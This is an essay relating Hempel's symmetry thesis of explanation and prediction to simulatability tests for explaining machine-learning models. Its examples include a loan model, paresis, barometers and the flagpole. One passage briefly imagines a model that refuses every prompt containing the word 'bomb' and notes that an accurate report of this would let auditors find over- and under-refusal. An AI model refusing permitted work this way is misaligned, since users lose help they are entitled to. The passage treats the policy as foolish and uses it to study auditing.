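# Does explaining a model mean being able to predict it? Hempel's symmetry thesis and human simulatability

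## The claim that explanations predict, and the test built on it

The symmetry thesis, best known in the form given by the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, holds that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. On this view, an argument that explains an event after it has happened could also have predicted it, if someone had put the argument together in time. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people, use a related idea. They judge an explanation of a model by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do, and call this property simulatability.

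Hempel's symmetry thesis and human simulatability both tie explaining to predicting, and in both it is easy to confuse two claims. The first is that predictive power is necessary for a good explanation, so an account that would not have let anyone predict the event is a poor explanation. The second is that predictive power is sufficient, so anything that lets people predict an event also explains it. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other.

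### Explanation as deduction from laws

Hempel was the main proponent of the "covering law" theory of explanation, which came out of his work with Paul Oppenheim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*, his approach dominated the philosophy of science during his two decades at Princeton. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) starts with the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops a little, then climbs quickly. It drops because the heat reaches the glass tube first, and the glass expands, giving the mercury more room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands considerably more than glass does, so the level rises.

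This account mixes two kinds of statement. Some describe particular conditions: the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury, and it went into hot water. Others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together they entail that the mercury will first drop and then rise. Hempel and Oppenheim call the statement that needs explaining the explanandum, and the set of statements that explain it the explanans. Hempel later named the whole pattern deductive-nomological (D-N) explanation, "nomological" meaning "having to do with laws". It looks like this:

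```
C1, C2, ..., Ck    particular conditions  \

>  explanans
L1, L2, ..., Lr    general laws           /
-----------------------------------------
E                                             explanandum
```

The line stands for logical deduction. An adequate explanation must meet four conditions. E must follow logically from the explanans, and the explanans must contain laws that the deduction needs, be testable by experiment or observation, and be true.

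Not every true generalization is a law. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel compared the law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure with the sentence "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald". The gas law supports claims about things that never happened, such as the claim that the oxygen in this cylinder would have expanded if someone had heated it at constant pressure. The sentence about the school board gives no reason to think that Robert Crocker would be bald if he were a member. It also cannot explain why an actual member is bald.

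The symmetry thesis follows from the schema. Hempel and Oppenheim observed that the same analysis fits scientific prediction, and that the difference between explanation and prediction is "pragmatic", depending on what people know and when. People explain E when they know it has happened and then look for the conditions and laws, and they predict E when they derive it from known conditions and laws before it happens. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless its explanans, taken into account in time, could have served to predict the phenomenon. Many everyday explanations do not meet this standard. For example, people say that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone, since the statement contains no laws and leaves out most of the relevant conditions.

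In the 1965 essay Hempel split the thesis in two:

- **First sub-thesis:** every adequate explanation is potentially a prediction. Predictive power is a necessary condition of explaining.
- **Second sub-thesis:** every adequate prediction is potentially an explanation. Predictive power is a sufficient condition of explaining.

In the first sub-thesis, "potentially" means that the explanans would have supported the prediction if the information had been available beforehand, whether or not anyone made the prediction or was in a position to make it. For explanations that rest on statistical laws, Hempel required only that the event was to be expected with reasonable probability, not with certainty. He defended the first sub-thesis against several critics and left the second as an open question.

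### Opaque models and two meanings of simulatability

A machine-learning model is a function, fitted to data, that turns inputs into outputs, such as a loan application into an approval or refusal. Some models are small enough to read, but others have so many parameters that their developers can print out every number and still not see why a particular input led to a particular output. Such a model is called opaque, or a "black box". *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) contrasts opacity with transparency, meaning some understanding of the mechanism by which the model works.

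An explanation method produces something a person can read or look at to understand a given model's outputs. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) use three types in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. Feature attributions score how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Rationales are justifications in ordinary prose, now mostly written by language models; when a language model justifies its own answer, the rationale is called a self-explanation. Concept-based explanations translate the model's internal computations into ideas that people recognize. Many such methods explain an output after the model has produced it, and Lipton points out that explanations of this sort can be useful without revealing how the model works. Their faithfulness, meaning how well they reflect the process that produced the output, is therefore open to doubt.

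Simulatability, broadly, is how accurately an observer can predict a model's outputs. The word has two narrower senses, which differ in the information the observer has.

In Lipton's sense, the observer has the model itself. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. This depends more on the model's size than on its type. Despite their reputation for being readable, a very deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton also notes that a tree can be enormous while the path from its root to any one leaf stays short, so a person could trace a single decision without being able to take in the whole tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses this sense, limiting the depth of its decision trees so that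 a human can inspect the entire model and calculate its output.

In the other sense the observer has an explanation, and the model can stay closed. This sense owes much to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, who wanted a way to measure the quality of explanations with lay people and simplified tasks, in place of costly trials with, say, doctors at work. They did not derive their tests from Hempel. They cite the D-N account as one of several views of explanation, remark that a formal definition remains elusive, and propose to settle the matter by experiment. Two of the experiments they suggest have become standard:

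- **Forward simulation.** The observer gets an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. The prediction counts as correct if it matches what the model does, even where the model is wrong.
- **Counterfactual simulation.** The observer gets an input, the model's output and an explanation. In the original version the observer then says what would have to change for the model to give some other, desired output.

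Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed both the counterfactual and the forward simulation tasks. They found the original counterfactual task hard to run on a large scale because people had to invent edits to the input, so they made the edits themselves and asked people to predict the model's output on the changed input. "Counterfactual simulation" now usually has this meaning, including in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). In forward simulation, they had people study explanations of one set of inputs and make predictions about another. This prevents label leakage, where an explanation reveals the output to be predicted without showing how the model reached it. Some attribution methods, for example, display the model's predicted probability next to the scores.

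Whoever makes the predictions is the simulator. At first this was always a person, but a second language model now often does the job.

### A loan model worked through

Suppose a lender's model computes a score, income minus twice the debt, and approves a loan when the score exceeds 20 (all figures in thousands). An applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 15 scores 45 − 2 × 15 = 15, so the model rejects the application.

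The refusal fits the D-N schema. C1 is the income, C2 is the debt, L is the model's rule, and E, the refusal, follows by arithmetic. Anyone who knew the rule and the two figures the day before could have predicted the result. Like the gas law, and unlike the sentence about the school board, the rule also determines what the model would have done with other figures, though it is not a law of nature because it holds only for one piece of software.

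Suppose two readers get different explanations of the refusal. The first learns that the score is income minus twice the debt, that the applicant scored 15, and that approval requires more than 20. The second learns only that "your debt was too high". We then change the application and ask both readers what the model will do.

| Changed application | Score | Model's output | Reader told "debt counts double" | Reader told "your debt was too high" |
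| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debt falls to 10 | 25 | Approves | Predicts approval | Cannot tell |
| Debt falls to 13 | 19 | Refuses | Predicts refusal | Cannot tell |
| Income rises to 60, debt stays at 15 | 30 | Approves | Predicts approval | May well predict refusal |

When the debt falls by 5, the first reader adds 10 points to the old score and gets 25, an approval. This reader can also do Doshi-Velez and Kim's original task, which is to say what would reverse the decision. Either a debt below 12.5 or an income above 50 would do so. The explanation needs to include the passing score here, because a reader told only that "debt counts double" could work out that the score rises by 10 but not whether that is enough.

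The second reader's explanation is true, and it implies that less debt should help. But the reader cannot tell from it whether a debt of 10 or 13 is low enough. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call a changed input "unsimulatable" when the observer cannot infer any output for it from the explanation. The last row is worse, because the reader may conclude that a debt of 15 is too high for anybody and so make a confident mistake. Like the explanation of the burst tyre, this one gives a real cause but leaves out the law and the other conditions.

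The European Union's highest court has decided a case much like this one. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her creditworthiness too low. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough, though both are closer to Hempel's schema than the explanation the Court said could be enough. That explanation would tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The toy applicant, for example, could be told, "with a debt of 12, the model would have approved you".

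### Where the thesis and the test differ

Simulation tests differ from Hempel's thesis in three ways, each of which affects what a test result can show. They involve new inputs rather than the explained event itself, real observers rather than an ideal reasoner, and measured accuracy rather than logical deducibility.

The first sub-thesis is about predicting E, the same event that the argument explains. The generalization "the model refuses anyone with an income of 45 and a debt of 15" is true and applies to any future applicant with those figures, and the refusal follows from it. Read literally, the four conditions arguably count it as an explanation of the refusal, which it could certainly have been used to predict. However, it can't be used to predict what the model does when the debt falls to 10. Hempel did value laws that cover new kinds of cases. One of his examples is Galileo's theory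 of projectiles, which explained why cannon shoot farthest at an elevation of 45 degrees and also implied that shots equally far above and below 45 degrees have equal ranges. But he treated such further predictions as a way of testing the laws. The first sub-thesis does not require them, although a simulation test usually consists entirely of such predictions.

Hempel requires only that the explanans would have supported the prediction if someone had known it and taken it into account, not that any actual person could manage the deduction. Chen and colleagues give a model's raw weights as the extreme case. The weights are a perfectly faithful account of how the model works, and together with the input and the model's rules of calculation they entail the output. An ideal reasoner given this "explanation" would score 100% in a simulation test, but a human participant could do almost nothing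 with it and would be guessing.

The last difference is that Hempel requires the explanans to entail E (or, for statistical laws, to make E probable to some degree), while experimenters count correct predictions, which people can make for reasons unrelated to the explanation. If the loan model refuses 80 of every 100 applicants, someone who always answers "refused" will be right 80% of the time without reading any explanation. A more informative measure is therefore the simulatability gain, the simulator's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 5 points. Chen and colleagues come closest to Hempel on this point. They ask people to judge whether the explanation, together with the original question and answer, entails an output for the new question, with common sense allowed as an extra premise, and they exclude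 questions for which it entails nothing.

Researchers draw two kinds of conclusion from such tests, and each relies on a different half of Hempel's thesis. One is that an explanation was bad because people failed to predict the model. This relies on the first sub-thesis, that every adequate explanation supports prediction. It also relies on two assumptions that Hempel did not supply: that the participants were capable of the deduction, and that a good explanation of one output should extend to others. Without them, a low score could just as well mean that the participants were tired or that the explanation was meant to cover only a single case.

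Inferring that people understand why a model behaves as it does because they can predict it requires the second sub-thesis. Hase and Bansal make this inference when they write that simulatability indicates that "a person understands why a model produces the outputs it does". Other researchers claim less. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses simulatability to capture how useful an explanation is, though it adds that simulatability can also be seen as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor has to be a person or a language model. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), Pres, Ruis and colleagues train language models to describe their own behaviour, and they likewise count an explanation as useful if it helps an outside simulator predict the model on related inputs. They imagine a model that reports refusing prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb".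 The policy would be foolish, but an accurate report of it would let an auditor work out where the model refuses too much and where too little. For this purpose prediction is the goal, so the second sub-thesis can stay open, as Hempel left it.

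## Must an adequate explanation have been able to predict?

For D-N explanation, the first sub-thesis is nearly trivial, because the explanans entails the explanandum no matter when anyone learns the premises. Hempel and Oppenheim nonetheless considered it very important. They thought that scientists aim to learn from events as well as record them, and that explanations matter because people can use them to predict new events and, to some extent, control them.

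Hempel's 1965 essay gives the first sub-thesis a wider basis that also covers explanations resting on statistical laws. Hempel argues that an answer to "Why did X happen?" must give information showing that X was to be expected, either with certainty or with reasonable probability. Otherwise the person who asked would have no adequate reason to say "That explains it". Most of the dispute over the sub-thesis is about this expectability condition.

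Hempel argues that the premises of a good explanation, if established independently, would give a doubter good grounds for believing that the event happened. He does not mean that people give explanations for this purpose, since someone who asks why a patient died already accepts that the patient died. But good grounds for believing something need not explain it. For example, experiments may give strong evidence that a chemical slows the growth of cancer cells without explaining why it does.

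His main historical example is Torricelli's explanation of why a lift pump cannot raise water more than about 34 feet above the surface of a well, which had puzzled his teacher Galileo. Torricelli proposed that the earth lies under a "sea of air" whose weight presses on the water in the well. When the piston rises, there is no air inside the barrel to push back, so the outside air forces the water up. The water stops rising when the column presses down as hard as the air does, which happens at about 34 feet.

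Because this account relies on general laws about liquids in connected vessels, it also applies to cases nobody had examined. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the air should support a mercury column of about 34/14 feet, or a little under two and a half feet. Torricelli tried it and found that it did. There is less air overhead at higher altitudes, so the column should also get shorter as someone carries the barometer uphill. A few years later, Pascal's brother-in-law carried one up the Puy-de-Dôme and measured the column on the way up and down. His readings agreed closely with the prediction.

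The mercury and mountain experiments tested Torricelli's laws on new cases, which is more than the first sub-thesis requires. Douglas makes this further use central in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*. She suggests that explanation is a tool for generating new predictions, though she does not revive the symmetry thesis.

### Causes that seldom have their effect

Michael Scriven began attacking Hempel's account in the late 1950s. His best-known counterexample is paresis, a late form of syphilis that attacks the brain. Only people with untreated syphilis develop it, so a doctor can explain a patient's paresis by saying that he had untreated syphilis. But most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis. Salmon's history of the debate, *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, puts the share who do at about 25%. The right prediction beforehand was therefore that this patient would not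 get paresis. Scriven concluded that the doctor's answer explains the illness but could not have been used to predict it.

Hempel replied that the doctor's answer is not an adequate explanation, because paresis so seldom follows syphilis. Syphilis is a necessary condition of paresis, and necessary conditions do not in general explain. Otherwise we could explain why a man won first prize in the Irish sweepstakes by pointing out that he had bought a ticket. Hempel gave a similar reply to Stephen Barker, who had argued that pneumonia can explain a patient's death even though most patients survive it. Hempel thought that "he had pneumonia" was not enough. If we add that the pneumonia was very severe and the patient old or weak, we may well have a probabilistic explanation, but then we could also have predicted the death with the same probability.

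In the sweepstake comparison, having a ticket explains why the man won and his neighbour, who had no ticket, did not. It doesn't explain why he won and the other ticket-holders did not. Syphilis likewise distinguishes the patient from people who never had the disease, but not from the three-quarters of untreated syphilitics who escape paresis. Under the expectability condition, an explanation must in effect answer the harder question of why this patient developed paresis when most untreated syphilitics do not. Scriven and Hempel disagree about whether every explanation has to do this, and the comparison alone can't settle their disagreement.

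Evolution raises a similar problem on a larger scale. Stephen Toulmin observed that no scientist had ever used Darwin's theory to predict the appearance of a new species, although many competent scientists credit it with great explanatory power. Scriven argued similarly. Hempel answered by separating the story of evolution from the theory of its mechanism. The story includes, for instance, the appearance of dinosaurs at a certain stage and their later extinction, but it doesn't explain either event.

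In Hempel's view, the theory of mutation and natural selection explains less than people suppose. It does not explain why the various kinds of dinosaur came into existence with the features they had. It may help explain why they died out, but only together with many further hypotheses about their bodies, their surroundings and the species they competed with. Hypotheses specific enough to give the extinction a probabilistic explanation could also have supported a probabilistic prediction of it.

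This reply is consistent, but it implies that much of what biologists call explanation is at best a sketch of one. Salmon, who considers evolutionary biology a statistical theory, thinks that Scriven's argument does not affect D-N explanation but seriously threatens Hempel's account of statistical explanation. In *A critical analysis of the thesis of the symmetry*, a 1979 graduate thesis that includes a case study of evolutionary theory, Lee denies that either evolution or paresis is a counterexample.

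### Premises known only in hindsight

In another group of Scriven's cases, the explanation seems complete, but nobody could have used it to predict the event. Suppose a man kills his unfaithful wife, and we explain the killing by his intense jealousy. People may have known that he was jealous, but the explanation requires that his jealousy was intense enough to drive him to murder, and we know that only because he killed her.

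Scriven's example of a collapsed bridge works the same way. Suppose that only an excessive load, external damage or metal fatigue could have brought the bridge down. Investigators rule out the first two and find signs of fatigue. Given that the bridge fell, they can conclude that fatigue was the cause and that it was severe enough to bring the bridge down. Without the collapse, they would have had no grounds for saying the fatigue was that severe.

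Hempel accepted both descriptions but denied that they refute his thesis, which is that people could have used the explanatory argument to predict the event *if* they had known its premises in time. In Scriven's cases they didn't know the premises, but that doesn't make the conditional claim false. No law of logic or nature rules out knowing such things earlier. The obstacle seems to be practical, and better instruments might remove it.

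Even the best scientific predictions depend on assumptions that nobody has established in advance. Astronomers who calculate where Mars will be next month assume that no unexpected comet will hit it in the meantime. They do not derive this premise about the future from their data about the present.

Hempel calls an explanation self-evidencing when the event itself is an indispensable part of the only available evidence for one of the premises. He works through the idea with skin cancer. Strong ultraviolet radiation causes some cases, but many people who receive it stay healthy, so knowing that someone was exposed does not allow us to predict cancer. Hempel suggests that the full explanation runs roughly like this:

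```
C1   This person was exposed to strong ultraviolet radiation.
C2   This person is radiation-sensitive.
L    Radiation-sensitive people develop skin cancer
     after strong exposure.
-------------------------------------------------------------
E    This person developed skin cancer.
```

Before the illness, a doctor may know C1 and L but has no reason to believe C2. Afterwards the doctor knows C1 and E, which together support C2. Once C2 is added, the premises entail E. They would also have entailed it earlier, and doctors will be able to predict E if someone invents an independent test for sensitivity. Hempel thinks this also helps with paresis, because the complete explanation presumably includes a further factor that separates the people with syphilis who develop it from those who do not.

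Hempel argues that this explanation is not circular, even though E supports C2 and C2 helps to explain E, because E is evidence for a premise and not a premise itself. The argument would be circular if someone used it to prove that the person had cancer, but whoever asks for an explanation already knows that. A self-evidencing explanation can have very strong support. For example, astronomers infer from dark lines in a star's spectrum that its atmosphere contains hydrogen or calcium, and then explain the lines by the presence of those elements. The inference is a good one if established theory implies that only those elements could produce the lines.

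The defence works, but almost too easily. If "radiation-sensitive" just means "liable to develop skin cancer after strong exposure", L is true by definition, and the explanation amounts to saying that the person was exposed and was liable to become ill from exposure. We could rescue any failed explanation in this way, by adding that the cause was strong enough on this occasion. "Jealous enough to kill" comes close to doing so. Such an argument entails the event and therefore passes Hempel's test, but only because a premise was made to fit. The premise gains content if we can check it independently of the event. Torricelli's explanation arguably began in the same position, because the 34-foot limit was at first the main evidence of how hard the air presses. The mercury column then provided a separate measurement.

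A refused loan applicant who is told only that "your debt was too high" has an explanation of this kind, as do many people who are told after the fact why a neural network failed. We know that the debt was *too* high because the model refused the loan. The word "too" makes the explanation practically entail the refusal, but we still can't use it to predict the model's decision on the next applicant.

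### What "could have predicted" means

In *Temporally-Asymmetric Principles, Parity between Explanation and Prediction, and Mechanism Versus Teleology*, the philosopher of physics Adolf Grünbaum defended Hempel by giving a physical reason why hindsight is so often better than foresight. Interacting systems can retain reliable traces of past interactions but not of future ones, apart from written predictions and one other class of advance indicators. For example, a footprint on a beach shows that somebody walked there yesterday, but the sand holds no comparable mark of who will walk there tomorrow. Investigators can therefore often establish the premises of an explanation only after the event.

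According to Lee, Grünbaum took the symmetry thesis to be about what follows logically from the premises, not about whether people can know those premises equally well before and after the event. On this reading, the examples of the bridge and the jealous husband show an asymmetry in knowledge, which Hempel never denied.

James Fetzer objected that Grünbaum had defended a different thesis from Hempel's. He thought Hempel's thesis was about scientific explanation in particular and that Grünbaum had extended it to scientific understanding in general, so a successful defence of the extended thesis would not vindicate the original. Fetzer thought the original was still open to criticism, especially Sylvain Bromberger's, and that explanation and prediction are symmetrical in some cases but not in others.

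Fetzer was right to distinguish the theses. But his objection only slightly weakens the conditional form of the first sub-thesis. Hempel stated that form himself, and it holds whatever we decide about understanding in general.

One of Bromberger's points does require a correction to the sub-thesis, and Hempel conceded it in a footnote to *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962). Some laws relate quantities at the same moment, such as the law that a pendulum's period is proportional to the square root of its length. We can explain why a pendulum has a certain period now by citing that law and its length now. But if an explanation uses only laws of this kind and particular facts simultaneous with the event, its premises contain nothing earlier from which to predict the event.

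Salmon's remedy is to read "prediction" as any inference from the known to the unknown. In this broad sense, someone who knows a pendulum's length but has not timed it can predict its period. The same reading covers inferences into the past, so an astronomer who missed a lunar eclipse could deduce that it took place from the positions of the sun, earth and moon afterwards. Hempel, too, declined to require that the conditions in an explanans come before the event. *Deductive Explanation and Prediction Revisited* (Suchting, 1967) also reformulated the deductive thesis more generally, to free it from some of the criticisms. These repairs work, but they move the thesis some way from what people normally want from a prediction. An engineer who wants a warning before a bridge falls can't use an inference that becomes available only afterwards.

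Nicholas Rescher made a more radical objection. He argued that the thesis depends on an unwarranted assumption about the universe, because the laws of nature might allow inferences in one direction of time but not the other. Hempel agreed that they might, and described a toy world to show how. A screen displays one colour each second. Blue is always followed by green, green and red are always followed by yellow, and yellow is always followed by red. If the screen is yellow now, it will alternate between red and yellow forever. But the laws don't determine whether it was green or red a second ago.

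In such a world, some events can be deductively explained from earlier states, while others allow no deduction of what came before them. Hempel argues that this has no bearing on the thesis, which holds only that if a past event has a deductive explanation, the same deduction could have predicted it. This is a matter of logic and does not require every event to be explainable or predictable.

### Improbable events

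Statistical explanation is the real test of the symmetry thesis, because its premises do not entail the event. In Hempel's standard example, John Jones has a streptococcal infection, takes penicillin and recovers. Most patients who receive penicillin for such infections recover, but not all, so the premises make his recovery highly probable but not certain. A simpler case is a white ball drawn from an urn containing 999 white balls and one black ball. The statistical law and the fact of the draw give that result a probability of 0.999. Hempel counts such an argument as an explanation only if the probability is fairly close to 1. He set no minimum, because any particular figure, such as 0.8, would be arbitrary.

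Hempel then had to deal with a problem that deductive explanations don't have. Suppose Jones's bacteria belong to a strain that resists penicillin. It can be true both that most patients on penicillin recover and that most of those with Jones's strain do not. If we could choose freely between these laws, we could "explain" the outcome whether or not Jones recovered.

Hempel's solution is the requirement of maximal specificity. Roughly, the explanation must use the probability for the narrowest relevant class to which our knowledge assigns the case. If we know about the resistant strain, or that Jones is over eighty with a weak heart, we have to take it into account, as a rational forecaster would have to. Hempel concluded that a statistical explanation acceptable given certain knowledge would also be acceptable as a prediction given that knowledge.

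So the first sub-thesis holds for statistical explanations too, but only because Hempel required them to make the outcome highly probable. His own urn example gives a reason to doubt that requirement. If the one black ball comes out, the urn, the method of drawing and the law are the same as if a white ball had come out. Yet on Hempel's account we can explain a white ball but not the black one, although we know just as much about how the black ball was drawn as we would have known about a white one.

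Richard Jeffrey and Salmon both concluded that an explanation need not make what it explains probable. In *Statistical Explanation* (1971), Salmon grants that Hempel's precept has "enormous intuitive appeal" but calls it incorrect. He later wrote that high probability has no particular virtue in itself and that an explanation should get the objective probabilities right. Using Alberto Coffa's terms, he called Hempel's view "epistemic", because it ties explanation to what someone could reasonably expect, and the rival view "ontic", because it ties explanation to the chances that exist in the world.

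Salmon replaces high probability with what he calls statistical relevance, which requires that a factor make a difference to the probability of the outcome. In one of his medical examples, almost everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers within a week, but so does almost everyone who doesn't, so the vitamin does not explain the recovery. Now suppose that 30% of patients with some neurotic symptom improve during psychotherapy, compared with 10% of those without treatment (the figures are invented). Most patients in therapy still don't improve, but when one does, Salmon thinks we can cite the therapy as at least part of the explanation.

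By this standard, untreated syphilis is relevant to paresis because it raises the probability of paresis from zero to about a quarter. The sweepstake ticket is also relevant to winning, since it raises the chance from zero to something very small. This seems tolerable if we say only that the ticket is part of the explanation and give the odds with it, though some readers will take it as an objection to Salmon.

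Hempel's requirement also has an odd consequence in a case he worked out himself. Ten tosses of a fair coin can produce 1,024 different sequences of heads and tails, each with a probability of 1/1,024. After any ten tosses, Hempel can explain why each of the other 1,023 sequences did *not* come up, because the probability that it would not was 1,023/1,024. But those 1,023 facts together amount to the fact that the actual sequence did come up, which had a probability of only 1/1,024. His account can therefore explain each of these facts but not all of them together, so it leaves the exact result of every set of ten tosses unexplained. Hempel accepted this as an inevitable feature of inductive arguments.

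According to quantum theory, some physical events are a matter of chance even when no information is missing. Norwood Russell Hanson argued in 1959 that no one can use the theory to predict that a particular radioactive atom will emit a beta particle, but that physicists can explain the emission completely once it has happened. Hempel replied that such an explanation is circular if its explanans includes the fact that the emission occurred. If the explanans includes only earlier conditions and the statistical laws of decay, he argued, it can show at most that the emission was highly probable, and a prediction could have shown the same. He noted that Henson had made similar comments in *Mr. Hanson on the Symmetry of Explanation and Prediction* (1963).

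The dilemma defeats the claim that physicists can explain the emission "completely", but it also shows how little Hempel's account allows them to explain. In his own example, radon has a half-life of 3.82 days. Ten milligrams contain so many atoms that after two half-lives the amount left is practically certain to lie between 2.4 and 2.6 milligrams, and Hempel can explain that. But a single atom has an even chance of decaying within 3.82 days, and his account requires a probability close to 1, so he can explain neither its decay nor its survival. He can't add a premise about a hidden "decay-sensitivity" discovered afterwards, as he could with skin cancer, because he himself says the rate of decay depends only on the element's atomic structure.

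Some philosophers accept that result. In *Probable Explanation* (1976), Mellor agrees with most of Jeffrey's and Salmon's criticisms but still holds that an explanation must make what it explains probable. He insists that the probabilities be objective, since people's expectations do not explain how coins land. Ten tosses of a fair coin have a high chance of including some tails, and for Mellor that high chance explains why they do. Ten heads in a row would presumably go unexplained. This position is coherent. We could say that physics explains why a radon atom has an even chance of decaying in a given period, but that nothing explains why one atom decayed and another didn't.

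### Which versions survive

Salmon distinguishes a narrow symmetry thesis, which covers only D-N explanations, from a broader one that also covers statistical explanations. He thinks the first sub-thesis can have no counterexample among D-N explanations, but that the paresis example refutes it when statistical explanations are included. He is right about D-N explanations, as long as the thesis stays conditional and "prediction" includes inferences about the present and the past. The stronger claim that someone must have been in a position to make the prediction is false, as the bridge example shows.

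Paresis is weaker evidence against Hempel than Salmon suggests, because Hempel can always suppose that some undiscovered factor separates the patients who develop it from those who don't. The black ball and the radon atom are harder for him to answer. If we can explain improbable events, an adequate explanation need not have given anyone reason to expect the event. Mellor avoids this conclusion by denying that we can explain improbable events.

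Both sides can accept a weaker requirement, that a statistical explanation must give the right probabilities. Someone who had the explanation beforehand could then have stated the correct odds, even if the event itself would have come as a surprise. This keeps a link between explanation and prediction, but a successful prediction is now one that gives the event's correct probability, not one that says whether it will happen.

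The change matters for simulation tests whenever a model's outputs are partly random, as when a language model samples its answers. Suppose a model is given the same application many times and approves it 70% of the time and refuses it 30% of the time. An observer whose explanation gives those exact odds does best by predicting approval every time, and will be wrong about every refusal. If the experimenter counts correct answers, the observer scores 70%, and the explanation looks mediocre. If the experimenter instead asks for the odds and compares them with how often the model approves, the same explanation gets a perfect score.

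## Why a sound prediction may explain nothing

According to the second sub-thesis, every adequate prediction is potentially an explanation. Hempel called this "open to question" in 1965 without settling it. But earlier in the same essay, he says that any explanation requires general principles, which are "not indispensable for prediction". This seems to rule out the sub-thesis, because if people can make sound predictions without laws but can't explain anything without them, then some sound predictions explain nothing. A few pages later he is more cautious, because it is harder than it looks to find a sound prediction that uses no laws.

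### Forecasts from past cases

The philosopher Israel Scheffler argued that a scientific prediction may rest on a finite set of data that includes no laws. Suppose an experimenter heats many metal wires and finds each time that the electrical resistance goes up. These results are good grounds for predicting that the next wire's resistance will go up, but they don't explain why it does. Similarly, a record of many coin tosses can support a forecast of the share of heads in the next series without explaining that share. In Salmon's example, he has tried many figs from one tree and found them all tasteless, so he warns a friend that the next one will be tasteless too.

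Hempel replied that the answer depends on what makes such inferences sound. In Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, past results give a forecast a definite probability on purely logical grounds, so the forecaster needs no law. Under some statistical theories, however, the forecast is sound only if the cases come from a random process with certain statistical characteristics. That assumption, when spelled out, is itself a statistical law, so the coin forecast would be an incompletely stated explanation. Hempel left the question open because probability theorists had not settled which view was right.

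Even if the second view is right, the missing law that this reply supplies may only restate the pattern. Sylvain Bromberger, whose work Salmon describes, considered the question "Why does this live oak keep its leaves during the winter?" He took the natural response, "All live oaks do!", as rejecting the question, which assumes that the tree is unusual, rather than answering it. Similarly, "All the figs on this tree are tasteless" doesn't explain why one of them is tasteless. Someone who predicts the loan model's refusals from its past record also learns nothing about income or debt.

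### Spots and barometers

Measles patients develop small whitish spots, called Koplik spots, on the lining of the cheeks early in the disease. If later symptoms such as the rash always follow, a doctor who sees the spots in a child can deduce that those symptoms are coming. This argument has the D-N form, but as Hempel says, we would not want to claim that the child developed the later symptoms *because* of the spots.

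Hempel did not think this refuted the second sub-thesis. Our reluctance may come from doubting that the generalization is a law. Perhaps a doctor could inject a little measles virus into the cheek and produce the spots without the full disease. Such cases would be so rare that the spots would still be a reliable warning. But the statement that the later symptoms always follow the spots would be false, and an argument that relies on it would not be a D-N explanation.

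The falling barometer is a better-known example of the same kind. Suppose a storm follows whenever the reading on a working barometer drops sharply. We can then deduce the storm from the drop, but the drop does not explain the storm. Salmon's reason is that atmospheric conditions cause both, and when two events are effects of a common cause, neither explains the other.

Salmon's *Why Ask, "Why?"?* (1978) makes this idea more precise using Hans Reichenbach's principle of the common cause. If two kinds of event happen together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, we should look for an earlier event that causes both. In the simplest cases, the two effects are independent once we account for the common cause. The invented figures below illustrate this with an imperfect barometer over 1,000 days.

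| Air pressure | Days | Days with a storm | Days the barometer falls | Storms on days it falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drops | 200 | 160 | 180 | 144 |
| Stays steady | 800 | 80 | 40 | 4 |
| All days | 1,000 | 240 | 220 | 148 |

Storms come on 24% of all days but on 67% of the days when the barometer falls (148 out of 220), so the barometer helps predict storms. On days when the pressure really drops, a storm comes 80% of the time whether the barometer falls (144 out of 180) or sticks (16 out of 20). On days when the pressure is steady, a storm comes 10% of the time whether or not the barometer falls. Anyone who already knows the pressure therefore learns nothing more about the chance of a storm from the barometer.

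Hempel's reply about the spots also works for the barometer. If someone put it in a sealed chamber and pumped out some of the air, the reading would fall but no storm would follow. The generalization is therefore not a law, and the second sub-thesis stands. But to show that the generalization fails, we have to ask what would happen if somebody produced the sign without its usual cause. This is a problem for Hempel, who wanted to analyse explanation in terms of laws, because here we need a judgement about causes to decide what counts as a law.

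### The flagpole

Bromberger's flagpole is more troublesome, because nobody doubts the law. A vertical pole stands on level ground in bright sunshine. Light travels in straight lines, so the length of the shadow depends on the height of the pole and the sun's elevation, meaning its angle above the horizon:

```
shadow = height / tan(elevation)        tan 45° = 1

From height to shadow:    10 m / 1 = 10 m
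From shadow to height:    10 m × 1 = 10 m
```

With the sun at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. We can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the height from the length. Both deductions have true premises, use the same law and meet all four of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions for an explanation. But only the first explains its conclusion, since the pole's height depends on whoever made it and not on its shadow.

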